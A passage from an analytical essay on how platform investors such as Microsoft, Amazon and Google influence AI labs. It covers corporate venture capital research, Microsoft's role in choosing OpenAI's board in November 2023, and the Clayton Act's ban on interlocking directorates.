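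This calculation leaves out the investor's future help. If the lab buys from another supplier, the investor may be less willing to finance the next round or to reserve scarce chips for it. If so, *D* is smaller than it looks, and may be negative. A young lab with only one rich backer might reasonably defer to it on a supply contract. The case for deferring weakens as the lab finds other sources of money and computing power.

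### Microsoft's rivalry with Amazon and Google

The exhibits in Musk's lawsuit show that Microsoft's leaders thought about OpenAI in similar terms. Musk's lawyers chose the documents to support his case, so they are a partial record, but several are private emails written years before the lawsuit.

When Microsoft agreed to invest its first $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. In July of that year, according to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told Nadella and other executives that if OpenAI succeeded, revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would far exceed any capped return. *b* mattered more to her than *s*. A cap makes the misalignment worse because an investor whose shares have reached it gains nothing from a further rise in the lab's value.

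Microsoft still expected a large return, however. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps, so Microsoft now shares fully in any rise in OpenAI's value. It therefore has more reason than in 2019 to accept a change that is good for the lab.

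Microsoft was paying attention to Amazon's ties with OpenAI from the day OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. The announcement listed Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a donor, and within hours Nadella asked his team whether OpenAI had invited Microsoft to take part. "AWS seems to have sneaked in there," he wrote. By August 2016 Microsoft had an internal slide deck about winning OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI was then receiving $50 million of computing from AWS for $10 million, under a contract due for renewal that September. The deck described this as a chance to take a high-profile customer from Amazon, and predicted a "halo effect" for the launch of Azure's graphics processors. Altman negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft, and OpenAI made Azure its main cloud that November.

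Microsoft limited what it would spend to win OpenAI's business. In 2017 it turned down OpenAI's request for 10,000 servers to train an AI system to play the video game Dota 2 because the deal would have cost too much, and Google got the work instead. Early the next year Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned colleagues that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure, but he doubted that avoiding this was worth what OpenAI wanted. Scott feared damage to Azure's reputation among other AI developers more than the loss of one customer's payments, and an investor would also count that damage as part of *b*.

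By 2019 competition from Google had become a stronger reason for Microsoft to invest. In June Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to develop the technology itself.

This fits a wider pattern described in Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, which finds that companies start investing in young firms after their own innovation deteriorates and stop when it recovers. Microsoft has completed only part of that cycle. It has launched models that compete with OpenAI's, and its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive, but it has kept its shares.

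Relying on OpenAI created a new risk that it would become more powerful than Microsoft. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* explains that IBM built its personal computer in the 1980s but bought the operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, which became the more powerful of the two. Nadella testified that Microsoft was handing over much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

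An investor in that position has good reason to fear that the lab's board will favour a rival. But Nadella's comparison was about OpenAI itself becoming the stronger company, and keeping people with ties to Amazon or Google off the board would do nothing to prevent that. Microsoft protected itself against this risk through access to OpenAI's intellectual property and the ability to build its own models.

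The fear of losing staff to a rival became urgent when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and many employees threatened to leave. Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary over a weekend and offered to hire Altman and his team, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella later testified that he would have preferred another outcome, but that the worst one would have been for "all these people" to leave and "go to our competition". Losing most of its staff would have damaged OpenAI about as much whether they went to Microsoft or to Google.

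At that time Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so a director close to Amazon could not quickly have moved much work there. Leaks, recruitment and later negotiations were therefore more realistic worries when Nadella objected that month to candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors. That changed in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match competing offers for OpenAI's new cloud work. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services in the same agreement, but six days after the restructuring closed it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. With fewer contractual protections, Microsoft now has more to lose from a board that prefers another supplier.

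### What start-ups concede to investors that compete with them

Economists and management scholars have studied a similar problem for years, mostly from the start-up's side. In *corporate venture capital*, an established company buys shares in a start-up, often for access to the technology as well as a financial return. The founders have to decide whether to take money from a company that might copy or obstruct them.

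Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, built a mathematical model of how a start-up chooses between a corporate investor and an independent venture capital firm. The corporation can help the start-up in ways that the independent firm cannot, but the start-up's success may also raise or lower the corporation's other profits. If the start-up's product is a complement, so that its sales increase the corporation's own, the founders do best to take the corporate money. If the product is a mild substitute, they prefer the independent firm. If it is a strong substitute, they do best to take money from both, with the independent firm as the active lead investor and the corporation as a passive partner. Founders earn least when the product is a mild substitute. Whether a rival's money is worth taking therefore depends both on how closely the products compete and on whether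 the founders can limit the rival's role.

Masulis and Nahata tested predictions from this model on 177 American start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2001. Several had more than one corporate investor, so there were 273 pairs of investor and start-up. They classified the pairs mainly with a directory that uses more than 3,000 product codes. An investor counted as a potential competitor if it shared a detailed code with the start-up. By this measure, 45% of the corporate investors were potential competitors and 52% were complementary.

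Start-ups gave competing corporate investors a smaller share of board seats than complementary ones, even after Masulis and Nahata allowed for how many shares each investor held and how early it had invested. Founders and managers also kept a larger share of seats where the corporate investors were mainly competitors, averaging 30.7% of the board, compared with 24.8% where the investors were mainly complementary. The median start-up gave its corporate investors no seats.

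The competitors also paid more. On average, they bought their shares at 49% of the company's later IPO price, while complementary investors paid 30%. The medians were much closer, at 30% and 25%, so a minority of very expensive purchases probably accounts for much of the difference in averages. Masulis and Nahata think competitors accept these terms because what they learn from the start-up is worth more to them than to other investors.

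At most a fifth of companies backed by venture capital go public, and they are usually the most successful ones, so the sample probably leaves out start-ups that a competing investor ruined by copying their products. The results show how successful companies contained a competing investor, but not how often containment fails.

Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008), in *Swimming with Sharks*, avoided this problem by following start-ups whether or not they succeeded. Their sample contained 701 technology companies in five industries, which raised money in 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. A corporation took part in about one round in five. They asked what made a start-up more likely to accept a corporate investor, and estimated the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) in each factor:

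| Factor | Increase in the probability of a corporate investment |
|---|---|
| Greater need for money | 10% |
| Greater need for manufacturing capacity | 4% |
| Later funding round | 4% |
| Stronger protection from trade secrecy | 2% |
| Stronger protection from patents | No significant effect |

Founders thus seem to take the risk when they need something corporations are unusually able to provide and can keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Waiting for a later round helps because a finished product is harder to copy or redirect than an early idea. A patent helps less, partly because the company has to publish the invention to get one.

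Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, focused on investors from the start-up's own industry. Among 1,646 start-ups that raised money in the 1990s, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up in its own industry if legal protection for inventions was weak, but more likely if protection was strong. They argue that a corporation will not invest until it has seen the invention, and that founders will not show it to a company that can legally copy it. This is compatible with the weak result for patents in *Swimming with Sharks*, because Katila and colleagues counted corporate investors from any industry, many of whom would have had little use for a copy.

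Several corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred to stay off the board, because a seat would bring a fiduciary duty to the start-up that could conflict with their employer's plans. Without a seat, they could pursue those plans more freely. Founders also had reasons to keep them off. One preferred corporate investors to be advisers or observers so that the board could still meet without them, adding, "I just don't think their interests are with you 100%."

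### How far the findings apply to AI labs

AI labs resemble the start-ups in these studies. They need exceptional amounts of money, the strongest predictor in *Swimming with Sharks*, and they protect many of their training methods through secrecy. Anthropic also limited its platform investors' formal power, as is optimal for a strong substitute in Hellmann's model. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company but have no ordinary votes. They therefore have fewer formal rights than the corporate investors with board seats in Masulis and Nahata's sample, who owned about 12% on average.

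OpenAI's early deal with Microsoft fits less well. In the 1979–2003 sample, venture capital firms took part in 84% of the funding rounds that corporations joined, and the average round raised about $4 million. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of what OpenAI's limited partners, its outside investors, had contributed. No independent investor of similar size could act as the lead. OpenAI also took the money more than three years before it released ChatGPT, so it lacked the protection a start-up gets by waiting until its product is mature.

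The studies also classify each investor as a complement or a competitor, but a platform investor is usually both. Amazon sells more cloud computing when Claude succeeds, but its own Nova models may lose customers. Under Hellmann's model, the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Microsoft's $10 billion of quarterly revenue from OpenAI suggests that, for now, the two companies gain more from each other's sales than they lose. Even a strongly complementary investor has reason to keep rival suppliers away from the lab, because its profit depends on the lab buying from it rather than from them. The corporate venture studies mostly examined investors copying or obstructing a start-up's product, so they cover this danger less.

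Share prices are also harder to compare, because an investor that expects a lab to spend part of the new money on the investor's cloud can afford to pay more for the shares, even if it is not paying for access to a competitor's secrets.

A lab might protect itself by having several partners. Battistini (2015), summarising a follow-up study by Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, reports that "social defences" can make up for weak secrecy or early timing, and that founders benefit from diverse relationships. Anthropic is an example, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply and finance it. If one of them pressed too hard, Anthropic could turn to the other two.

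None of these studies measured how often corporate investors try to keep other people off a start-up's board. Masulis and Nahata counted only the seats investors received, but an investor can influence appointments without holding a seat. The closest evidence is a 2008 study by Cumming and Johan, which Masulis and Nahata cite. It found that corporate investors were more likely than others to seek extra veto rights over important decisions when they expected a conflict with the founder.

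## The choice of OpenAI's new directors in November 2023

Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon during a five-day crisis at OpenAI. At the time, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole organisation. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on that board and no right to appoint directors.

### The dismissal and Microsoft's job offer

Three directors, including Shivon Zilis and Reid Hoffman, had left the board earlier in 2023, leaving six members. Four of them voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at a think tank on security and technology; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo of Quora. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman. Sutskever had written a report for his fellow directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of making OpenAI a poor place to develop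 safe AI, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft learned of Altman's removal from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, whom the board had told the night before. She phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, GeekWire reports. Nadella thought a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He asked the board for specific reasons and never got them. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft's first concern was whether fraud, a security problem or some other misconduct lay behind the decision. By Sunday, Scott had settled on a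 more personal explanation, telling colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*).

Microsoft began preparing for Altman's departure within a day. On Saturday morning Nadella texted him, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence") and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. On Sunday OpenAI's board replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. He wanted to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI, and from founding their own company.

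On Monday 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made such threats much more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage" to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Most people who threaten to resign have to find another job and may lose unvested shares, but Microsoft was proposing to hire everyone at once and match what they stood to lose.

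People Matters reports that Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and testified that he wanted to help the board keep control of its own employees. That may well have been his intention, but the offer still strengthened Altman's position against the directors, who now risked being left with a lab with almost no staff. Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

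Nadella was also asking for changes to the board by then. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reported on Monday evening that Nadella had signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance. He left open whether Microsoft would seek its own seats.

### The text thread of 21 November

On Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return with the directors who had fired him, and he and the directors had to agree on their replacements. He kept Nadella and Scott informed by text message, and Nadella later added Brad Smith to the conversation. The thread became public in January 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, with the names of the rejected candidates blacked out. A version with many of those names restored came out when Nadella testified in May.

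Altman expected a board of five. Nadella asked whether Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, was still part of the plan, and Altman said he was. The other places were "still up in air". Altman then asked whether one particular person would be acceptable, and Nadella answered, "No." That person was probably Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed two candidates, Greene and Bing Gordon. Scott had suggested Gordon, but his response to Greene was "strong no" and then "Strong strong no."

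Gordon is a video-game executive and a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. He had spent 14 years on Amazon's board and kept ties to the company afterward, GeekWire reports. Scott dropped the idea once Nadella mentioned the Amazon connection.

The table shows how Microsoft's executives responded to the main candidates.

| Candidate | Background | Who raised the name | Response from Microsoft | Joined the board |
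|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella and Scott opposed her | No |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella objected | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | Scott called her "great" | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Favourable | March 2024 |
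| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | Favourable | No |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive, Netflix director | Smith | Favourable | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former Netflix marketing chief, former LinkedIn director | Smith | Scott agreed | No |
| Jeff Weiner | Former chief executive of LinkedIn | Scott | Favourable | No |
| Larry Summers | Former US treasury secretary | Already in Altman's plan | Smith thought him too risky | November 2023 |

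Scott also listed Amy Rao of Human Rights Watch, Emilie Choi of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Julia Hartz of the ticketing company Eventbrite, Maynard Webb, who had run the call-centre company LiveOps, and Ciporra Herman, who had worked in finance at Facebook. He offered to leave Microsoft for six months and join the board himself, adding that he was "not really serious", and Nadella gave that message a thumbs-down.

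None of these people was on the board that Altman described later that day. It had shrunk to three members: Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, who was the only old director to stay. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle an investigation into Altman's firing. Smith worried about Summers, whom he called smart "but so mercurial", and warned Altman that Summers would be deciding Altman's future.

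Altman did not much like the arrangement either, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this" and asking, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent the number. Altman thanked the group and looked forward to "a long-term configuration you can really depend on". OpenAI announced the three-person board that night.

The new board was supposed to be temporary. A week later, Meyer (2023) relayed reports in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft did get a non-voting observer. Desmond-Hellmann joined in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat. Summers stayed until November 2025, when he resigned after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

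### Ties to rivals and ties to Microsoft

Greene's and Gordon's ties to Microsoft's competitors counted against them, but nobody in the messages GeekWire quoted treated a tie to Microsoft as a problem.

The clearest comparison is between Greene and Weiner. Greene ran Google Cloud until January 2019. Weiner ran LinkedIn, which Microsoft had owned since December 2016, until June 2020, so his link to Microsoft was more recent than Greene's to Google. Scott rejected Greene as firmly as he could but put Weiner on his own list.

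Kilgore is a weaker example because she sat on LinkedIn's board only before Microsoft bought the company. Scott, who had also worked at LinkedIn, mentioned her time there when he endorsed her. Smith's connection with her was more current, because he was a director of Netflix alongside both Kilgore and Sweeney, the two people he recommended. Desmond-Hellmann had run the charity of Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. These ties would not have made any of them agents of Microsoft, but Greene was hardly an agent of Google either, almost five years after leaving it.

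A director's loyalty to Microsoft could matter to OpenAI more often than an old loyalty to Google, because the new board would have to negotiate with Microsoft repeatedly. In 2025, for example, the two sides had to agree on how much of the restructured business each would own.

Microsoft's executives were acting for Microsoft, so the outgoing directors had to check the candidates for ties to the company themselves, as did Altman to the extent that he was acting for OpenAI.

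Nadella's explanation, that Greene and Gordon had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, also seems too broad. Facebook's parent company, Meta, had released its own large language models in 2023, so it too competed with Microsoft in AI. Yet Scott suggested Herman, and Nadella's own choice was Desmond-Hellmann, who had been on Facebook's board until 2019. Taylor and D'Angelo had each been Facebook's chief technology officer. Unlike Meta, Google and Amazon had large cloud businesses that could have taken over OpenAI's computing work from Microsoft. Two objections are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit a fear of losing OpenAI as a cloud customer at least as well as a general concern about competitors in AI.

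From OpenAI's point of view, the objection to Gordon was stronger than the one to Greene. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors. Gordon's continuing ties to Amazon could therefore have created a conflict for OpenAI even if Microsoft had never invested in it. Greene no longer held the post that tied her to a competitor. Past posts are usually the weakest kind of competitor tie, and OpenAI could have asked her to sell any large holding of stock in Google's parent company.

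D'Angelo, who stayed on the board, ran Quora, and Taylor was about to launch Sierra, so both had a current interest in a business close to OpenAI's. Smith's only reported objection to the three-person board was to Summers.

### Control or advice

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit's board despite having no formal role in its governance. They used it to support the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust. The jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. One of the lawyers, Marc Toberoff, told reporters that Nadella had a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit and had personally vetted the nonprofit's new directors. He said a giant corporation was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit".

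Steven Molo, who questioned Nadella in court, also brought up an interview from the time of the crisis. Nadella had told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was not hands-off with OpenAI: "we are below them, above them and around them." Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology and had wanted to reassure people that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI collapsed. This is plausible, because Microsoft's customers were using OpenAI's models and he was also trying to assure them that their services would continue. So the remark is poor evidence about the choice of directors.

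Nadella testified about the thread, saying that Altman and others at OpenAI had come to him for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. When a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered, "None." Bret Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one.

Nadella said his aim was for OpenAI to have experienced directors. He described the old board's handling of the firing as "amateur city" and his own suggestions as "mostly general business leaders". Most of the names fit that description. But a wish for experience cannot explain why he turned down Greene, who had co-founded the software company VMware and run one of the world's largest cloud businesses, or Gordon, who had been a director of Amazon for 14 years. The only reason he gave for rejecting them was their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

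Musk's lawyers also asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. He answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that the challenge was to have a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up".

This argument had some merit. Within three days the old board had lost the confidence of almost all its staff, and safety expertise would not have helped it plan the dismissal better or explain it more clearly. Shear, the interim chief executive, also denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. But Nadella had never learned the board's detailed reasons, so he was not in a good position to rule safety out. Sutskever had raised safety in his report, and the nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that very powerful AI would benefit humanity. A board of business leaders could have steadied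 the company without being able to judge whether its models were safe.

Nadella was not obliged to suggest an AI safety expert, and one such expert among a dozen suggestions would not have settled who joined the board. Altman and the outgoing directors agreed on the three-person board, which also had no AI safety specialist. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the safety committee, joined the board in August 2024.

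### How much influence Microsoft had

Greene's absence from the board is weak evidence that Microsoft kept her off it. Neither of the candidates Nadella opposed joined the board, but almost nobody else in the thread did either. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially chose none of them.

Gordon's case reveals even less about Microsoft's power, because Scott suggested him. Microsoft dropped its own candidate, and OpenAI may never have been interested in him. Greene is therefore the only known candidate whom someone at OpenAI may have wanted and Microsoft opposed. It is not known how seriously the outgoing directors were considering her.

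Smith's objection to Summers is a better test of Microsoft's influence, because OpenAI had to accept or reject it, and it appointed Summers anyway. The objection was milder than Scott's to Greene, though, and concerned temperament. Nadella asked to speak to Summers instead of backing Smith. Summers's appointment therefore shows that Microsoft could not get its way on everything, but not what would have happened if Altman had insisted on a candidate from Google or Amazon.

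Desmond-Hellmann is the only person Microsoft succeeded in getting onto the board. She joined almost four months after Nadella suggested her, and a charity's board might have chosen her anyway because of her record. Toberoff overstated Microsoft's role when he told reporters in May 2026 that it had vetted the people on OpenAI's boards. Of the foundation's eight directors at the time, only Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann appear in GeekWire's account of the thread.

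Nadella's answer of "None" is correct about Microsoft's legal powers over appointments, but in practice Microsoft had a good deal of leverage. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff was still open while Altman was negotiating. In the reported thread, nobody threatens to use either of these over a board candidate. Microsoft would hardly have needed to, since everyone involved knew how much OpenAI depended on it.

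Altman's motives make the thread harder to interpret. He needed computing power and money from Microsoft if he returned to OpenAI, and a job at Microsoft if he did not. That gave him a reason to ask for Microsoft's opinion and sound grateful for it, whether or not he meant to follow it. He also had a personal interest in who joined the board, because the new directors would oversee the investigation into his conduct and could fire him again. If he already had doubts about Greene, Nadella's "No" would have given him a convenient reason to drop her.

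The thread also covers only part of what passed between Nadella and Altman. They spoke by phone during the crisis, and Nadella evidently knew about an earlier version of the plan when he asked on Tuesday whether Summers was "still the plan". By then, Bloomberg News had reported that investors had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Taylor. Microsoft may therefore have had more say over the final three directors than the messages suggest, or it may only have heard about a deal that others were making. Altman's exchanges with the outgoing directors would be better evidence of Microsoft's influence, particularly if they showed whether he told those directors that Microsoft had objected to Greene.

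## The legal ban on sharing directors between competitors

When Nadella objected to Greene and Gordon, Greene had already left Google and Gordon had left Amazon's board. American antitrust law therefore didn't bar either of them, because it bans only certain current ties. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time. Lawyers call this an *interlock*. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the ban, also use the word when two agents of the same company serve on rival boards.

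### Who and what Section 8 covers

The ban, set out in the U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), applies to corporations engaged in commerce, other than banks. Someone can break it by being an officer of one company and a director of a competitor. An officer is an executive whom the board elects or chooses, which includes a chief executive but not an ordinary engineer.

Two companies are competitors under Section 8 if an agreement between them to stop competing would violate antitrust law. For example, Google and OpenAI are competitors because agreeing on a common price for chatbot subscriptions would be illegal price fixing. Companies can be competitors even if they have made no such agreement and most of their business is in different markets. Yaron Nili, a law professor who studies shared directors, complains that this test has no clear boundary. He adds in *Horizontal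 Directors* (2020) that the agencies usually settle cases by quiet negotiation, so few rulings exist to guide companies.

Each company must also have more than a minimum amount of capital, surplus and undivided profits, which is roughly what its owners have paid in plus the profits it has kept. The FTC set this threshold at $54,402,000 for 2026. Even above it, the ban does not apply if any of these exceptions does:

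- Either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200.
- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

A company's competing sales are its revenue, in its last full financial year, from products that compete with the other company's. Under the U.S. Code, a director who was eligible when elected has a year to leave if a later change, such as a new product, makes the two companies competitors.

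An interlock can be illegal without proof that the shared director did any harm. In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court explained that Congress wanted "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations". Price fixing and leaks between boardrooms are hard to prove, while a company loses little by giving up a board seat. The companies cannot defend an interlock by showing that the director was useful or honest. Recusal from sensitive discussions may deal with a conflict of interest, but it does not make the interlock legal.

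The law also covers directors who never leak anything. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School told Garfinkle (2026, *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z*) that directors who owe a duty to both companies do not want to encourage either to hurt the other. They might also encourage the companies to merge, which would end the competition.

### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company and an AI lab share a director. The cloud company has $20 billion of capital and sells $10 billion of services a year, including $150 million of AI models that compete with the lab's. The lab has $900 million of capital and $400 million of annual sales, including $300 million from products that compete with the cloud company's. A year later, the cloud company's competing sales have grown to $250 million and the other figures are unchanged.

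| Test | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Do both companies have capital above $54,402,000? | Yes | Yes |
| Are either company's competing sales below $5,440,200? | No | No |
| Are either company's competing sales below 2% of its total? | Yes, the cloud company's are 1.5% | No, they are 2.5% and 75% |
| Are both companies' competing sales below 4% of their totals? | No, the lab's are 75% | No, the lab's are 75% |
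| Does the ban apply? | No | Yes |

In the first year the director may serve on both boards, even though three-quarters of the lab's revenue faces competition from the cloud company. In the second year no exception applies, and a director who was eligible when elected would have a year to leave one of the boards. The 2% exception helps very large companies most, because they can build a substantial rival product before it reaches 2% of their sales, and platform investors are among the largest companies in the world.

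### Different agents on two boards

An investor with stakes in two rivals could send a different employee to each board, so that no individual served on both. The agencies' theory is that the investor itself would still break the law, because a "person" in antitrust law can be a company, and a company can serve on a board through an agent. The theory also covers a company that places an agent on a competitor's board, so it could apply to a platform investor.

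The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a brief the Justice Department and FTC filed in Musk's suit against OpenAI, relies mainly on three rulings. The court in *TRW* held that Section 8 binds the companies that choose directors as well as the directors. In *Square D v. Schneider* (1991), a New York trial court accepted that a company could violate Section 8 by trying to place its agents on a competitor's board. Another New York court wrote in *Reading v. Oaktree* (2003) that without this reading, companies could evade the law "simply by designating agents to serve their bidding".

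To decide whether a director is an agent, the court has to determine from the facts whether they are really serving on behalf of the company that sent them. This leaves room for a defence, because an investor's nominee still owes loyalty to the company on whose board they sit. But an employee who reports back to the investor and depends on it for pay will have trouble arguing that they serve independently.

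Miles, Lemley and Van Loo argue in *Anticompetitive Directors* (2025) that courts can already treat an investment firm's employees as its agents, but concede that such arrangements are "of questionable legality". In a 2023 issue of Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle*, antitrust lawyers warn that the agencies should respect the statute's limits. Three of them, Nandu Machiraju, Darley Maw and Daniel Gao, think Congress's 1990 amendments make Section 8 a poor tool for an ambitious enforcement campaign.

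Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, is the closest parallel to an AI lab. The Chinese technology company Tencent owns a large stake in Epic and also owns Riot Games, which competes with it. In December 2024, under scrutiny from the Justice Department, Tencent removed two directors from Epic's board and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there unilaterally. Tencent agreed to this without a court ruling, so the episode is mainly evidence of the department's view of the law.

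### Hoffman, Templeton and Apple

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, joined Microsoft's board in 2017. According to the dates Musk's side gave the court, he was also on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023. Because one person sat on both boards, the agencies would not need the agent theory. They would have more difficulty showing that Microsoft and OpenAI competed enough at the time for the ban to apply.

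Microsoft had revenue of about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so its sales in competition with OpenAI would have had to reach almost $4 billion to exceed the 2% limit. Microsoft earned much more than that from search advertising, and ChatGPT can replace some web searches. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and began charging for it the following February, so it earned no subscription revenue from ChatGPT in its last full financial year before Hoffman left. OpenAI's other main business was selling developers access to its models, and Microsoft had no equivalent business with sales anywhere near $4 billion. On these figures, Hoffman's two posts were probably legal.

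Competition was much clearer when Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in November 2023. By then ChatGPT had paying subscribers, and Microsoft earned nearly 6% of its revenue from search and news advertising. In April 2024 a Justice Department official said the department was "on the lookout for AI competitors sharing board members", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. In its annual report later that month, it named OpenAI as a competitor in AI and search advertising.

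Microsoft could reply that it was mainly OpenAI's supplier and reseller. That is true of much of its AI business, but Section 8 also applies to companies that compete only in part. A firm choosing an AI assistant for its staff might compare Microsoft's Copilot with ChatGPT, even though both have used OpenAI's models. In their brief, the agencies also raised the possibility, without taking a position, that the partnership was close enough to be "an unregulated merger". In that case, Microsoft and OpenAI might not be separate competitors under Section 8, but Microsoft would have to explain why merger law did not apply instead.

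For Templeton, the harder question is whether she was a "director". The agencies argued that a company cannot send an observer to a meeting if Section 8 would bar it from sending a director. They were less definite about observers in general, writing only that one "may be" a director in certain circumstances. The law's purpose supports the agencies, because an observer hears the same secrets as a director and can pass them on. But the wording favors Microsoft, because it refers to a "director or officer" and an observer cannot vote. The ruling in *Obasi* that observers were not similar enough to directors also helps Microsoft, although it concerned liability for a share prospectus.

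For Section 8 to apply, Templeton also had to hold a qualifying position at Microsoft. A vice-president counts as an officer only if the board chose them. If Microsoft's board did not choose Templeton, the agencies would need to argue that Microsoft itself served on OpenAI's board through her as its agent. That argument is stronger for Templeton than for most directors nominated by investors, because she was a current Microsoft employee and Microsoft held the right to the seat.

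Both Hoffman and Templeton attended board meetings of OpenAI's nonprofit, a charity. Charities have no general exemption from American antitrust law, but Section 8 measures a company's size by its capital and profits, which are poor measures for an organisation without shareholders. OpenAI's sales also came from a subsidiary, and in *Kennecott Copper v. Curtiss-Wright* (1978) an appeals court read the statute literally and declined to treat two parent companies as competitors merely because their subsidiaries competed. The agencies could answer that OpenAI's nonprofit board ran the whole organisation and so was also responsible for the subsidiary's product plans.

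Few other sources address whether Section 8 covers nonprofits. A law student's opinion piece in The Sling applies it to trustees of universities, which are also nonprofits, but this is an argument for extending enforcement, not a ruling. The question has mattered less for OpenAI since its October 2025 restructuring, because the business now has its own board and is an ordinary corporation for this purpose.

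Apple would have been in a stronger legal position than Microsoft. In early July 2024, news outlets reported that Phil Schiller, who runs Apple's App Store, would become an observer on OpenAI's board as part of a deal to put ChatGPT on iPhones. After Microsoft withdrew about a week later, OpenAI dropped the plan and said it would hold regular meetings with its partners and investors instead. Apple sold no chatbot of its own, and with annual revenue of about $383 billion, it could have had more than $7 billion of competing sales and still qualified for the 2% exception.

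Microsoft and Apple, two long-standing rivals, would have heard the same confidential discussions at board meetings. Section 8 does not forbid that, because it applies to people who serve two competing companies, not to competitors who meet on a third company's board.

### OpenAI directors who run other companies

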